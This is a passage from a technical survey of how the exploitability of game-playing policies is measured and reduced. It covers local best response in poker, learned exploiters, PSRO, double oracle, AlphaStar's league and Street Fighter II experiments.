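The last setting targeted the second round because DeepStack relies most on its networks there. The same setting had won between 847 and 1,227 mbb/g from Hyperborean 2014, Slumbot and Act1. Changing the bet sizes that DeepStack considered for its next action made little difference, and the tester still lost at least 383 mbb/g.

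These results are good evidence that DeepStack lacks the gross weaknesses of the competition programs, since the same simple tester found those easily. They do not put an upper limit on its exploitability, and the lower bound of −383 adds nothing because exploitability can never be below zero. The tester can also miss large flaws. It lost 536 mbb/g to the program with four actions in one setting and won 2,403 from it in another. *DeepStack* concludes that either the program is much less exploitable than its predecessors or finding its flaws requires a more sophisticated search.

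Milec and colleagues found that local best response can stop working early in a solver's run. They tested it against policies from successive stages of a CFR run in Leduc poker, a game small enough that exact best responses can be computed. After 34 iterations, local best response could no longer win anything, and it did worse as the solver continued. But the solver was still correcting errors in the policy, and an exact best response profits from any that remain.

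The DeepStack paper proves an upper bound on the exploitability of an idealised version of the program. The bound shrinks as the networks become more accurate and the solver runs longer. To play at human speed, the actual program considers only a few bet sizes when it looks ahead, and the paper acknowledges that the bound therefore does not apply to it.

### Later programs, up to 2026

*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (2020) introduced ReBeL, which learns by self-play and, like DeepStack, solves small games as it plays. The local best response had to call in the first two rounds and could then fold, call, bet the pot or go all in. It lost 881 mbb/g to ReBeL, with a standard deviation of 94. The paper lists this result beside the local best response's loss of 383 mbb/g to DeepStack. The larger loss shows only that ReBeL profits more from this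 opponent's mistakes, not that ReBeL is less exploitable.

In *OpenHoldem*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a program by reinforcement learning alone, and local best response lost more than 335 mbb/g to it over 40,000 hands. They concede that this does not prove the program flawless but still consider its exploitability low.

In September 2026, *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* reported an even larger loss for the tester, 1,623 ± 159 mbb/g, against a program trained by self-play for four days on one graphics processor. The tester used the same options as in the ReBeL test. All three programs also played Slumbot, so they can be compared, although Slumbot and the test conditions may have changed between papers.

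| Program | Tester's result (mbb/g) | Program's result against Slumbot (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues' program | −336 | +111 |
| ReBeL | −881 | +45 |
| 2026 self-play program | −1,623 | +14 ± 37 |

The two columns rank the programs in opposite orders, and neither measures exploitability. The tester lost the most to the program that did worst against Slumbot and the least to the one that did best.

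In early training runs of the 2026 program, newer versions kept beating older ones while doing worse against Slumbot. The researchers traced this to bets that training had stopped exploring, and added random actions to fix it. Their tester could only bet the pot or go all in, so it was poorly suited to finding such a weakness, and its result does not show how well the finished program handles other bet sizes.

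A test result also applies only to the exact program tested. *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks* (2020) describes a reconstruction of DeepStack that lost to Slumbot by 63 ± 40 mbb/g, while Li and colleagues' reconstruction beat Slumbot by 103 mbb/g. Li and colleagues also varied the number of solver iterations per decision, and their program lost to Slumbot by 224 mbb/g with 500 iterations but won by 93 mbb/g with 1,000. The original DeepStack's results against the local best response may not hold for any of these versions.

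Other recent work relies on matches against one strong program. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) offers researchers a commercial poker program, GTO Wizard AI, as a standard opponent. In 2022, GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb/g over 150,000 hands. Milec and colleagues' search won about nine times as much from the version of Slumbot they tested, so a program's loss to even a very strong player can be far smaller than the most it could lose.

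*PokerSkill* (2026) tests language models at poker only against GTO Wizard AI. One reason is cost, which is about $0.30 per hand for GPT-5.5 at its longest reasoning setting. A local best response would cost far more, because evaluating each bet would require querying the model about its response with each of about a thousand possible hands. Even at one cent per query, that would cost about $10 per bet, and each answer would reveal only one action instead of the probability of a fold.

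## Training an opponent to find a policy's weaknesses

Running local best response for longer does not make it a better opponent, because it always assumes that nobody will bet again. A learned opponent does not make this assumption. It plays against the policy under test, does more of whatever wins, and can keep training for as long as the tester has compute. This also works outside poker, since it needs only the rules of a game and a policy to play against.

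### Freezing one player

Reinforcement learning adjusts a program's play towards whatever earns more reward. It works best when the same action in the same situation keeps earning the same reward on average. Self-play breaks this condition because the opponent is learning too, so an action that won early in training may lose later. Freezing one player's policy restores the condition. The frozen player may still randomise, but its probabilities no longer change, so the learner can treat its moves as chance events, like the shuffle of the cards. The learner then faces a single-agent problem, and the best solution is a best response to the frozen policy.

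This holds even when the learner cannot see everything. Its next observation depends on the cards, the frozen policy and its own latest action. The learner's strategy cannot make one hidden card more likely than another, because it must act the same way in all states it cannot tell apart. It also does not need to randomise, since a frozen opponent cannot adapt to a pattern.

If the opponent in the three-card game always bets with the king and bets with the jack a quarter of the time, a responder who holds the queen and faces a bet is up against the king 80 per cent of the time. Calling then loses 1.2 chips on average, and folding loses 1. A learner that knows none of these probabilities can still discover that folding is better by trying both actions many times and comparing the averages. If the opponent were learning too, the better action could change, because calling is better once the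 opponent bluffs with the jack more than a third of the time.

Each call in this game wins or loses two chips, so the learner needs about 250 calls to distinguish a gap of 0.2 chips from luck. If the opponent bluffed a little more often and the gap were only 0.02 chips, the learner would need about 30,000 calls. Small weaknesses therefore take far more calls to find than large ones, and a full-sized game has an enormous number of decisions where one could occur.

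### Approximate best response

Timbers and colleagues were concerned that neural networks can blunder after subtle changes in their environment, and that ordinary match results seldom reveal this. Their method, approximate best response, combines reinforcement learning with a search that looks ahead before each move. The search runs many simulations, each with four steps:

1. Draw a hidden state, such as the opponent's cards, at random. Bayes' rule gives the exact probability of each one, based on how likely the frozen policy was to make the moves seen so far.
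2. Play on from that state. The frozen policy supplies the opponent's moves, and the search picks the exploiter's moves, favouring those that did well in earlier simulations or that a neural network recommends.
3. On reaching a position that the search has not yet explored, use the network's estimate of the result.
4. Update the average result of each action the exploiter took. The search keeps one set of averages for all the states that the exploiter cannot tell apart, so the exploiter cannot act on a card that it should not see.

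In the three-card game, the opponent would hold the king in four of every five simulations. The network trains on the exploiter's games, so its recommendations improve during training.

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that taught itself chess, Go and shogi, also uses a network to guide its search. But it plans as if the opponent played as well as it does, so it rejects setting a trap that a strong player would avoid. The exploiter tests whether the frozen policy falls into the trap.

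To get the exact probabilities in the first step, the method needs the frozen policy's action probabilities for every hidden state, as local best response does. A plain reinforcement learner needs only the opponent's moves, so it can also test a program whose probabilities are unavailable.

In small poker and dice games, where exploitability can be calculated exactly, approximate best response came close to the true value. These games were useful for checking the method, since a learned opponent is unnecessary when exact calculation is possible.

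Timbers and colleagues also ran the method against several programs based on AlphaZero. When no exact answer is available for comparison, a failed search is hard to interpret, because the program may be very difficult to beat or the exploiter may be too weak to find a way to beat it.

### Exploitability as all or nothing

In games such as chess and Go, where both players see everything, a policy that never randomises gives the same replies whenever the exploiter repeats its moves. An exploiter that finds one winning line can therefore win every game it plays from that side.

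In a version of Go without draws, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, perfect play wins from one of the two seats. In that seat, a policy that never randomises has an exploitability of 0 if it beats every opponent and 2 if any opponent can beat it. In the other seat its exploitability is always 0, because even a perfect player would lose. The average over both seats is therefore either 0 or 1, so a strong player with one flaw can get the same figure as a player who always resigns.

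Randomising a policy's moves makes its loss rate against its worst opponent less extreme. Suppose a winning line depends on ten particular replies, and the policy makes each of them 95 per cent of the time. The line then runs to its end in only about 60 per cent of games, and the exploiter needs good answers to the other replies to win more often. The loss rate still doesn't measure how hard the worst opponent was to find.

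Timbers and colleagues therefore propose reporting how much training an exploit needs. This measure distinguishes a program that an exploiter can beat after a few minutes of training from one that takes weeks of training to beat, even if both have the maximum exploitability. Developers can also use it to tell whether a new version has improved.

The training needed to find a weakness depends on the attacker as well as on the policy. A better learning algorithm, or an exploiter that starts from a copy of the policy instead of from random play, could find the same weakness with much less training. Computing time also varies between machines, so counts of games and network updates are easier to compare. Once someone finds a winning line against a deterministic program, anyone who learns it can repeat it without training.

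### Searching a few moves ahead

A learned exploiter must retrain for each new policy. Milec and colleagues avoid this with continual depth-limited best response, which needs only one trained network per game and can then respond to any policy during play. Like DeepStack's network, it takes the probabilities of the hands each player may hold and estimates what each hand is worth if both sides play perfectly from then on.

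At each decision, the program builds the game tree a set number of moves ahead. It fixes the opponent's choices in this tree to those of the policy under test and uses the network's estimates for positions at the edge. It then finds the responder's best actions in this small game, plays one and repeats from the new position, keeping its earlier decisions fixed.

An exact best response needs only one pass through the tree, but this small game needs repeated passes because the value of a hand at the edge depends on which hands the responder would still hold there. Those hands depend on the choices the program is computing. The program therefore uses counterfactual regret minimisation, adjusting its actions and getting new estimates from the network until the result settles.

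Assuming perfect future play is more cautious than assuming, as local best response does, that nobody will bet again. If the network's estimates are exact, the responder earns at least the value of the game on average, whatever policy it faces. Local best response has no such guarantee, which is why it could lose hundreds of mbb/g to DeepStack.

Milec and colleagues compared their method with approximate best response in Leduc poker and three sizes of Goofspiel, a game in which players bid cards for prizes. In their version, players do not see each other's bids. The opponent chose its actions uniformly at random. The table gives each method's winnings as a percentage of what an exact best response would earn. The last column shows the equilibrium policy that does best against this opponent.

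| Game | Approximate best response | Search, 1 move ahead | Search, 3 moves ahead | Search, 5 moves ahead | Best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 98% | 74.4% | 96% | 97.1% | 32.6% |
| Goofspiel, 4 cards | 97% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% | 77.1% |
| Goofspiel, 5 cards | 95% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% | 50.4% |
| Goofspiel, 6 cards | 97% | 90.7% | 100% | 100% | 45.9% |

Both methods won nearly as much as possible against a random player. But such a player is easy to beat, and even an equilibrium policy that made no attempt to exploit it won a third to three-quarters of the maximum. In these small games, the search also had exact values for the positions where it stopped looking ahead, which a network in a large game cannot provide. A good exploiter must score high on this test, but a high score does not show that it would find a subtle flaw.

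Looking further ahead does not always help. Suppose the responder is choosing between two branches. In the left branch the opponent will make a mistake worth 1 chip three moves later, and in the right branch one worth 10 chips six moves later. A one-move search assumes perfect play after the next move, so it rates the branches equally and may go right by chance, winning 10 chips. A three-move search detects only the smaller mistake and always goes left. The responder needs to look six moves ahead to win the 10 chips reliably.

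This search won 1,774 mbb/g from Slumbot, well ahead of local best response. Approximate best response, the learned opponent, had won 1,259 mbb/g from the same version. All three methods could only fold, call, bet the pot or go all in. The 1,259 figure was published without a margin of error, so it is unclear whether the learned opponent was worse than local best response, but it did not clearly improve on a method that needs no training. Going by these averages, a tester who had run only the learned opponent would have underestimated Slumbot's exploitability by at least 500 mbb/g.

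An opponent built to beat one policy may itself be easy to beat. Milec and colleagues call both their own method and approximate best response extremely brittle for this reason. This weakness does not matter when measuring how exploitable a frozen policy is, but it makes such opponents risky to use against anyone whose play might change.

### Several attempts on a fixed budget

Two training runs with the same settings can produce exploiters of very different strength because they start from different random seeds. Researchers can therefore train with several seeds and keep the best result. Each run gives a lower bound on exploitability, and the largest is the most informative. The average over the runs is also a lower bound, but a looser one.

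If each run has a 20 per cent chance of finding a particular weakness, ten runs will all miss it about 11 per cent of the time. If the chance is 3 per cent, they will all miss it about 74 per cent of the time. Extra seeds do not help if the learner cannot find the weakness at all, for example because the tester has left out the bet size it requires. Using different kinds of learner, or adding a search method, guards against this better than adding seeds, as the Slumbot results show.

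Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, used a fixed budget of this kind when testing whether learning a model of a game, then training partly on games the model generates, reduces the number of real games needed to train a policy. They could calculate exploitability exactly in small games, but not in 13-card Goofspiel or in Battleship on a 5 by 5 board. For these they froze each policy and trained ten exploiters against it from each seat, using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each exploiter trained for 3,000 steps and then played 100,000 games to measure its winnings. Their estimate adds the best result from each seat, which gives a lower bound on NashConv.

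Evaluating five training methods at three saved stages of training, with ten training runs per method, two seats and ten seeds, requires training 3,000 exploiters for each game.

The table shows the estimates for four of the methods at the end of training. Magnetic mirror descent and regularised Nash dynamics are learning algorithms that keep a policy close to a reference policy so that training does not cycle.

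| Training method | Goofspiel, 13 cards | Battleship |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent | 0.732 | 1.022 |
| Magnetic mirror descent with learned model | 0.763 | 0.817 |
| Regularised Nash dynamics | 0.356 | 1.155 |
| Regularised Nash dynamics with learned model | 0.168 | 1.169 |

The learned model more than halved the estimate for regularised Nash dynamics in Goofspiel, but Holeček and Lisý found no difference in win rate when policies trained with and without the model played each other in that game. They consider the budgeted estimate more reliable than head-to-head results, because a match measures strength against only one opponent. They also warn that the estimates can be compared only with others made on the same budget, not with the exact figures from the smaller games.

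Comparing policies by their exploiters' results, even when the exploiters have the same budget, assumes that they fall short of the true NashConv by similar amounts against every policy. Suppose policy A has a true NashConv of 0.5 and policy B has 0.6, but B's weaknesses are harder to learn. The exploiters might reach 0.4 against A and only 0.3 against B, which would make B look safer. Running the same search in a game small enough to compute NashConv exactly would give some idea of how large these gaps can be, though they may grow with the size of the game.

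Keeping the best of ten results favours lucky ones, which pushes the estimate up slightly. If every game scores between −1 and 1, the average of 100,000 games has a standard error of at most about 0.003, and the best of ten equally good exploiters would appear about 0.005 too strong. The error for both seats together is about 0.01, which is small compared with the estimates in the table.

### How a weak exploiter makes a policy look safe

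If an opponent is poorly trained, it wins less against the frozen policy, so the policy looks less exploitable than it is. Apart from luck in the final games, the error is always in this direction. A developer who wants a low estimate of exploitability can therefore get one by stopping the training early, and may not realise that the opponent was poorly trained.

NashConv can never be negative, because each player could always keep its current policy, so a search has clearly failed if its exploiters' results from the two seats add up to less than zero. It has also failed if a simpler opponent wins more than the trained one. The tester should then mark the search as a failure and report the best opponent found by any method. Recording the exploitability as zero would imply, without evidence, that the policy has no weaknesses.

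Other failures still produce a plausible positive estimate of exploitability. Suppose the strongest exploit needs six particular moves in a row, and the learner has ten options each time. A learner that starts by moving at random will complete the sequence about once in a million games. If the early moves also lose a little when the rest do not follow, it will learn to avoid them long before it reaches the reward. It may settle on a small exploit elsewhere, which the tester will then report.

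If a plot of the exploiter's winnings over training is still rising when the training budget runs out, the final figure is too low. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the search is complete, because the curve also flattens when the exploiter is stuck on a small exploit.

Testers can also check the exploiter by giving it a policy with a known weakness. They might alter the policy so that it folds too often after one rare sequence of bets, calculate how much an opponent could gain, and see whether the exploiter finds the weakness. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust a low score on the original policy. Even finding it shows only that the exploiter can find weaknesses of that kind, at that depth in the game and within that budget.

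## Training against a growing population of policies

A developer can use an exploiter to improve the policy it beats. The developer trains the policy until it beats the exploiter, freezes the new version, trains a new exploiter against that version, and repeats. Each round fixes the latest weakness, but in a game with cycles the fix can reopen an older one, so the process may never end.

### Chasing the latest opponent

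Suppose training in rock-paper-scissors starts with a policy that always throws rock, and each new policy is a best response to the one before. The policies cycle through rock, paper, and scissors forever. Each one beats its predecessor in every game, so a developer who tests only against the previous version sees constant success, even though every policy has an exploitability of 1.

Real learners change their policies in small steps, but they can cycle too. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with the Disc game, in which each policy is a point on a disc. A policy's payoff against another is the product of their distances from the centre and the sine of the angle by which it is ahead. On a disc of radius 1, a best response to any policy is the point on the rim a quarter-turn ahead of it, which wins an amount equal to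 that policy's distance from the centre. A policy's exploitability is therefore its distance from the centre, so only the centre is unexploitable.

Suppose a learner starts at a distance of 0.1 from the centre and plays against a copy of itself. At each step it moves in the direction that most improves its result against the copy, by a tenth of its distance from the centre. That direction is always at right angles to the line from the centre, so the learner circles the disc and its distance from the centre grows by about half a per cent per step. It reaches the rim after about 463 steps and a little over seven laps. It beat its previous version at every step, but its exploitability rose from 0.1 to 1.

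Self-play works when a policy that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones. Balduzzi and colleagues note that it has an advantage in games that fit the Elo model. A learner gains little from more games against an opponent it already beats almost every time, and self-play supplies an opponent of equal strength. Problems arise when beating the latest version doesn't guarantee beating the earlier ones, because self-play discards them.

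### Keeping the old policies

Double oracle, an algorithm that McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003, keeps every policy it has found. In each round it computes the equilibrium of the game restricted to those policies, finds a best response to that equilibrium in the full game, and adds it to the collection. It stops when no response does better than the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, starting from rock, it runs as follows.

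| Policies found | Equilibrium among them | Best response in the full game | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Each a third of the time | No move earns more than 0 | 0 |

The exploitability stays at 1 until the last policy is added. In the second round, the equilibrium drops rock because paper beats it, so double oracle plays what the chasing learner played at that stage. But double oracle keeps rock in its collection, so it can build the uniform mixture once scissors is added. A developer who watched only the exploitability would have seen no progress before then.

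Fictitious play, an older method, responds to the equal-weighted average of all earlier policies. After rock and paper, the average plays each half the time, and the best response is paper again. After one rock and two papers, paper and scissors do equally well against the average. If the method switches moves whenever there is a tie, the exploitability of the average is 1/2 with two policies, 1/3 with three, 1/4 with four and 1/10 with ten. The average improves from the start but is still slightly exploitable after ten rounds, whereas double oracle finishes in three.

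### Policy-space response oracles

In a large game, neither method can compute exact best responses. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact calculation with reinforcement learning. Their method, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), starts with a policy that plays at random for each player and repeats four steps:

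1. Play every policy of one player against every policy of the other and record the average results in a table.
2. Compute from the table a mixture for each player, which gives each policy a probability.
3. Freeze the opponent's mixture and train a new policy against it. Before each training game, draw one of the opponent's policies at random according to the mixture, and use it for the whole game.
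4. Add the new policy to the collection and play the games that the table now lacks.

The program that computes the mixture in step 2 is called the meta-solver, and developers can choose it freely. Several older methods differ only in this choice.

| Method | Whom the new policy trains against |
|---|---|
| Self-play | The policy now in training |
| Iterated best response | The most recently finished policy |
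| Fictitious play | Every finished policy, with equal probability |
| Double oracle | The equilibrium mixture of the finished policies |

The equilibrium mixture often gives a policy no weight, as it did with rock in the second round above, so the new policy gets no practice against it. Lanctot and colleagues therefore set a minimum probability for every policy. With a setting of 0.4 and four policies, for example, each gets at least 0.1. In Leduc poker, 0.4 gave the lowest NashConv of the settings they tried.

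### Policies that fit only their training partners

Lanctot and colleagues also measured how closely policies that learn together become fitted to each other. They used laser tag, a grid game in which two players each see only part of the map and score a point for hitting the other twice with a beam. They trained pairs of policies several times, changing only the random seed, and then had policies from different runs play each other.

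On the smallest map, pairs of policies that had trained together scored 30.44 points between them on average, while pairs from different runs scored 20.03, a loss of 34 per cent. On the largest map, where players saw a smaller share of it, the average fell from 20.15 to 5.71, a loss of 72 per cent. The researchers then used a version of PSRO that trains ten levels of policies in parallel, each against mixtures of the levels below it. This reduced the loss to 5.5 per cent on the smallest map and 15 per cent on the largest. In two other grid games, one about collecting apples and one about reaching a destination, policies from separate runs played together almost as well as training partners did.

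Players in laser tag lose no points when they are hit, so the game is not zero-sum, and the experiment measured total scores instead of exploitability. It shows that a policy that does well against its training partner may not do well against a policy it has not trained with, even one trained in exactly the same way. Playing against such a policy is a much milder test than playing against an exploiter.

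In two-player Leduc poker, PSRO and its parallel version at first reduced NashConv faster than neural fictitious self-play, which implements fictitious play with neural networks. Both PSRO versions then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play reached a lower NashConv. Lanctot and colleagues think this is because neural fictitious self-play learns an average of its past policies at every decision, while PSRO only chooses among complete policies at the start of a game. Late in a hand, PSRO's behaviour then depends on the few policies in the mixture that reach that point. PSRO did better against fixed opponents, including a random policy and a near-equilibrium policy.

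### The guarantee and what it assumes

Double oracle stops only when neither player can gain by switching from the mixture to any policy in the full game, so the final mixture is an equilibrium. It must eventually stop because a finite game has a finite number of pure policies and every round before the last adds a new one. The same argument applies to PSRO if it uses the equilibrium mixture and exact best responses.

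Double oracle may take an impractical number of rounds to finish. In the worst case it has to find every pure policy in the game, as it did in rock-paper-scissors. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a 2024 survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, cites a proof that with certain tie-breaking rules the number of rounds grows exponentially in some classes of game with hidden information. In practice, developers stop before the process finishes.

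Reinforcement learning also does not give exact best responses, so when a learner fails to beat the mixture, the mixture may be an equilibrium or the learner may be too weak to find a better response. According to the survey, PSRO with the equilibrium mixture still converges if the learner has some chance of finding a profitable response whenever one exists.

If a developer knew that every learned response came within some amount ε of the best one, a failed search would show that no opponent could win more than ε above what the mixture already concedes. But in a large game, ε is unknown.

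### Why exploitability can rise during training

A developer who stops PSRO early may end up with a worse mixture than an earlier round produced. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three policies. The payoffs below reproduce it, and each entry is what the row's policy wins from the column's.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 0 |
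| B | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Double oracle starts with A, which loses 1 to B, so the exploitability is 1. It then adds B. Since B beats A, the equilibrium between the two is to always play B, but B loses 2 to C, so exploitability rises to 2. It falls to 0 only when double oracle adds C, which never loses. (McAleer and colleagues sum exploitability over both players, so their figures are twice as large.) In a larger version of the game with nine policies, exploitability rose in every round except the last.

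This problem arises because the small table's equilibrium protects only against policies already in the table. McAleer and colleagues instead choose the mixture of known policies that loses least against its strongest opponent in the full game. With A and B available, that mixture plays A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. The opponent's best options, B and C, each earn 2/3 against it, so exploitability falls from 1 to 2/3. Exploitability can never rise under this rule, because the previous mixture is still available after each policy is added.

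In the same example, B and C are equally good responses to the new mixture, but B is already in the collection. If the learner returns B, the algorithm stays at 2/3. The proof that the method reaches an equilibrium therefore requires it to choose a new response whenever one is available, and McAleer and colleagues acknowledge that a reinforcement learner may struggle to do so.

Finding the safest mixture exactly requires solving a game in which the opponent may play any strategy, which takes too much computation in large games. Anytime PSRO, the practical version, trains one opponent against the mixture while shifting weight away from the policies that opponent beats, but it isn't guaranteed to find the safest mixture. In 13-card Goofspiel, it had lower estimated exploitability than PSRO. In Leduc with neural networks, the two finished with similar exploitability, but Anytime PSRO's fluctuated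 much less. In a test game with continuous actions, PSRO needed about five million games before its mixture was as safe as the untrained policy it started with.

The Goofspiel and continuous-action figures come from learned opponents, so they are lower bounds on exploitability. In Leduc, where McAleer and colleagues used a simpler learner, the final policies from both versions of PSRO were still far more exploitable than those from counterfactual regret minimisation.

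### Diversity in a population

In the Disc game, an equal mixture of a population's policies can have an exploitability of 0 even if none of those policies can win by much. This is true of three policies evenly spaced around the centre, each 0.1 away from it, because their equal mixture behaves like the centre. An equal mixture of three policies evenly spaced on the rim also has an exploitability of 0. But against an opponent on the rim, the best of the inner three wins at most 0.1, while the best of the outer three wins between 0.5 and 1.

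PSRO with the equilibrium mixture stops at the inner triangle because no policy beats the centre. Balduzzi and colleagues wanted training to continue outwards, so they defined a measure of diversity. It multiplies the winner's margin in each pair of policies in the equilibrium by the probability of drawing that pair, then sums the results. The score is 0 if a single policy dominates, about 0.003 for the inner triangle and about 0.29 for the outer one.

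To raise this score, their algorithm trains each policy in the equilibrium only against the policies that it already beats or ties with. Training a policy on its weaknesses, as a coach normally would, can lower the score. If the rock policy in a Disc game triangle trains against paper, it moves towards scissors, and if all three policies do this, the triangle shrinks towards the centre. Training rock against scissors instead pushes it outwards and makes its wins more decisive.

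Balduzzi and colleagues tested the idea on Blotto, with ten coins and three areas, and on a smooth variant, differentiable Lotto. They compared finished populations in pairs by letting each side play its best mixture and seeing which side won. Their method beat PSRO with the equilibrium mixture, PSRO with equal weights, and self-play. The two older PSRO versions performed about equally well. When the researchers kept every policy that self-play had produced instead of only the last, self-play slightly outperformed both older versions in Blotto, so keeping old policies mattered more in that game than the choice of training opponent.

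These scores compare populations with each other and do not measure exploitability. The triangles show that diversity can grow a hundredfold while the mixture's exploitability stays at zero. Balduzzi and colleagues also warn that if every policy has a narrow weakness of its own, the method may fill the population with specialists that each exploit one opponent and do nothing useful against the rest.

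Researchers are still studying how to choose the mixture. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) reports lower exploitability than the other PSRO variants in its own tests, which include Leduc poker and Goofspiel.

### The cost of all those best responses

Every round of PSRO trains a new policy for each player, which means solving a full reinforcement learning problem. To reduce the number of practice games, Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, had both players' current mixtures play each other, recorded the games, and trained both new policies on the same recordings.

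The Leduc poker experiments used 100 rounds and 10,000 practice games for each new policy, so standard PSRO used two million games and the shared version one million. The simplest form of sharing worked in the tiny game of Kuhn poker but stalled at a high exploitability in Leduc. The recordings contain only moves that the current mixtures make, but a best response often depends on other moves.

The researchers fixed most of this problem by letting each player switch, with some probability δ, to the new policy it was training. With δ at 0.5, the final NashConv was close to standard PSRO's with half as many practice games. Training the players separately in every tenth round closed the rest of the gap with little extra training. These results are averages over only three random seeds.

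Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek also prove that if every new policy is within ε of the best response to the altered mixtures, then at the end no player can gain more than ε + 2Rδ by deviating, where R is the difference between the largest and smallest possible payoffs. At δ = 0.5, the setting that worked best, the second term equals R. No player in any game can gain more than R by changing policy, so the guarantee adds nothing at that setting. Even at δ = 0.1, the bound is weak for Leduc, where players can win or lose up to 13 chips. R is then 26 and the second term is 5.2, more than the NashConv of two players who act at random.

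The count of practice games also excludes the games needed to fill the table of results. After 100 rounds, each player has about 100 policies, which makes 10,000 pairings. At 3,000 games per pairing, the number McAleer and colleagues used for Leduc, filling the table would take 30 million games, 15 times as many as the training. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles*, remove the table by adjusting the mixture while the new policy trains against it, much as Anytime PSRO does. On Kuhn and Leduc poker, they report exploitability similar to that of earlier versions of PSRO, with a tenth of the data and a fiftieth of the running time.

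### AlphaStar's league

DeepMind's AlphaStar is the best-known system to have trained against a population. StarCraft II hides most of the map from each player, and players choose one of three races with different units. AlphaStar learned first by imitating human games and then by playing in its league of current and past agents. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) describes three types of agent, with separate copies for each race:

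- Main agents play against themselves and everyone else in the league. They are the agents that DeepMind wanted to use in the end.
- Main exploiters play only against current and past main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters play against the whole league, to find weaknesses that all its agents share.

An exploiter does not have to be good at the game in general. One that knows only a reckless early attack is still useful if that attack beats the main agent, because the main agent then has to learn to defend against it. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the league saves a copy of a main exploiter once it wins often enough or has trained for a set time, then resets the exploiter to its starting point. The reset keeps it from spending the rest of training on one strategy.

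The league picks training opponents according to how the learner has been doing against them, rather than by computing an equilibrium. One such rule weights each opponent by how often the learner loses to it. If the learner beats three opponents in 90, 50 and 20 per cent of games, it would meet them in about 7, 36 and 57 per cent of its practice games. Fictitious play would give each a third, so the learner would waste many games on an opponent it already usually beats.

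*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of officially ranked human players and reached Grandmaster level with all three races. AlphaStar earned this ranking against people who were not trained to beat it, so the ranking does not measure how it would perform against opponents who were. It also does not show how much the league contributed, since AlphaStar had other advantages, including initial training on human games.

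Because the main agent is a single network, it must do any necessary randomising itself. PSRO's convergence guarantee applies to a mixture of policies, so it does not cover the main agent.

### A fresh opponent in Street Fighter II

Ding's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), compares a league with simpler training on a smaller scale, then tests the resulting policies with new exploiters. The game is Street Fighter II, a one-on-one fighting game. Both players used Ryu, and the policies' only input was the screen.

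Ding compared five training methods, all using the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. In independent learning, two policies train against each other, and each treats the other as part of the environment. Two-timescale learning does the same, but one policy learns much more slowly, which in theory helps training converge. The other three were fictitious self-play, PSRO and a league modelled on AlphaStar's. Ding then froze the policy with the highest Elo rating from each method and trained a new PPO exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. Each pair of figures in the table covers the left and right sides of the screen. The last row is a policy trained only against the game's built-in opponent.

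| Training method | Training steps (millions) | Best Elo rating | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% / 91% |
| Two-timescale learning | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% / 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% / 95% |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% / 88% |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% / 94% |
| Built-in opponent only | n/a | n/a | 99% / 99% |

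The exploiter won at least 88 per cent of its games against every method, whereas it would win half against an unexploitable policy. The league and PSRO produced the strongest policies in matches between methods, but the exploiter beat them about as often as it beat the policies from independent learning. On average, it won 94 per cent of games against the league and 93.5 per cent against independent learning, although the league had trained for about 14 times as many steps. Differences of a few points mean little, because there were only three random seeds and the margins of error were up to five points.

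The built-in opponent at its hardest setting, with ratings of 1395 and 1541, outranked most of the trained policies. People could also beat the trained policies fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as playing defensively and landing well-timed low kicks.

The test is harsher on PSRO than on the league, because PSRO produces a mixture of policies and Ding froze only one of them. In rock-paper-scissors, any single move played every time loses to a best response, even though an equal mixture of the three cannot be exploited. The 97 and 88 per cent figures therefore do not measure the exploitability of PSRO's mixture. The test does suit a league, which aims to produce one strong main agent.

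### When simpler training does as well

Population methods exist because plain self-play can cycle, but small changes to self-play can prevent that. One such change is an entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for keeping its probabilities spread out. With a bonus of a suitable size, the best reply to an opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays each move with a probability proportional to e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the move's average payoff, instead of putting all its probability on one move.

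The first policy again always throws rock. Paper earns 1 against it, rock 0 and scissors −1, so the new reply throws paper 67 per cent of the time, rock 24 per cent and scissors 9 per cent. Its exploitability is 0.42. The reply to that policy, computed in the same way, has an exploitability of 0.19, and the next two replies have 0.15 and 0.09. The policies still cycle, but each reply is closer to the uniform mixture.

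If the bonus is only a fifth as large, the replies become too extreme and the cycling returns. Practical algorithms therefore also limit how far the policy can move in one update. A large bonus causes a different problem in games where the equilibrium isn't uniform play, because it pulls the policy towards uniform play anyway.

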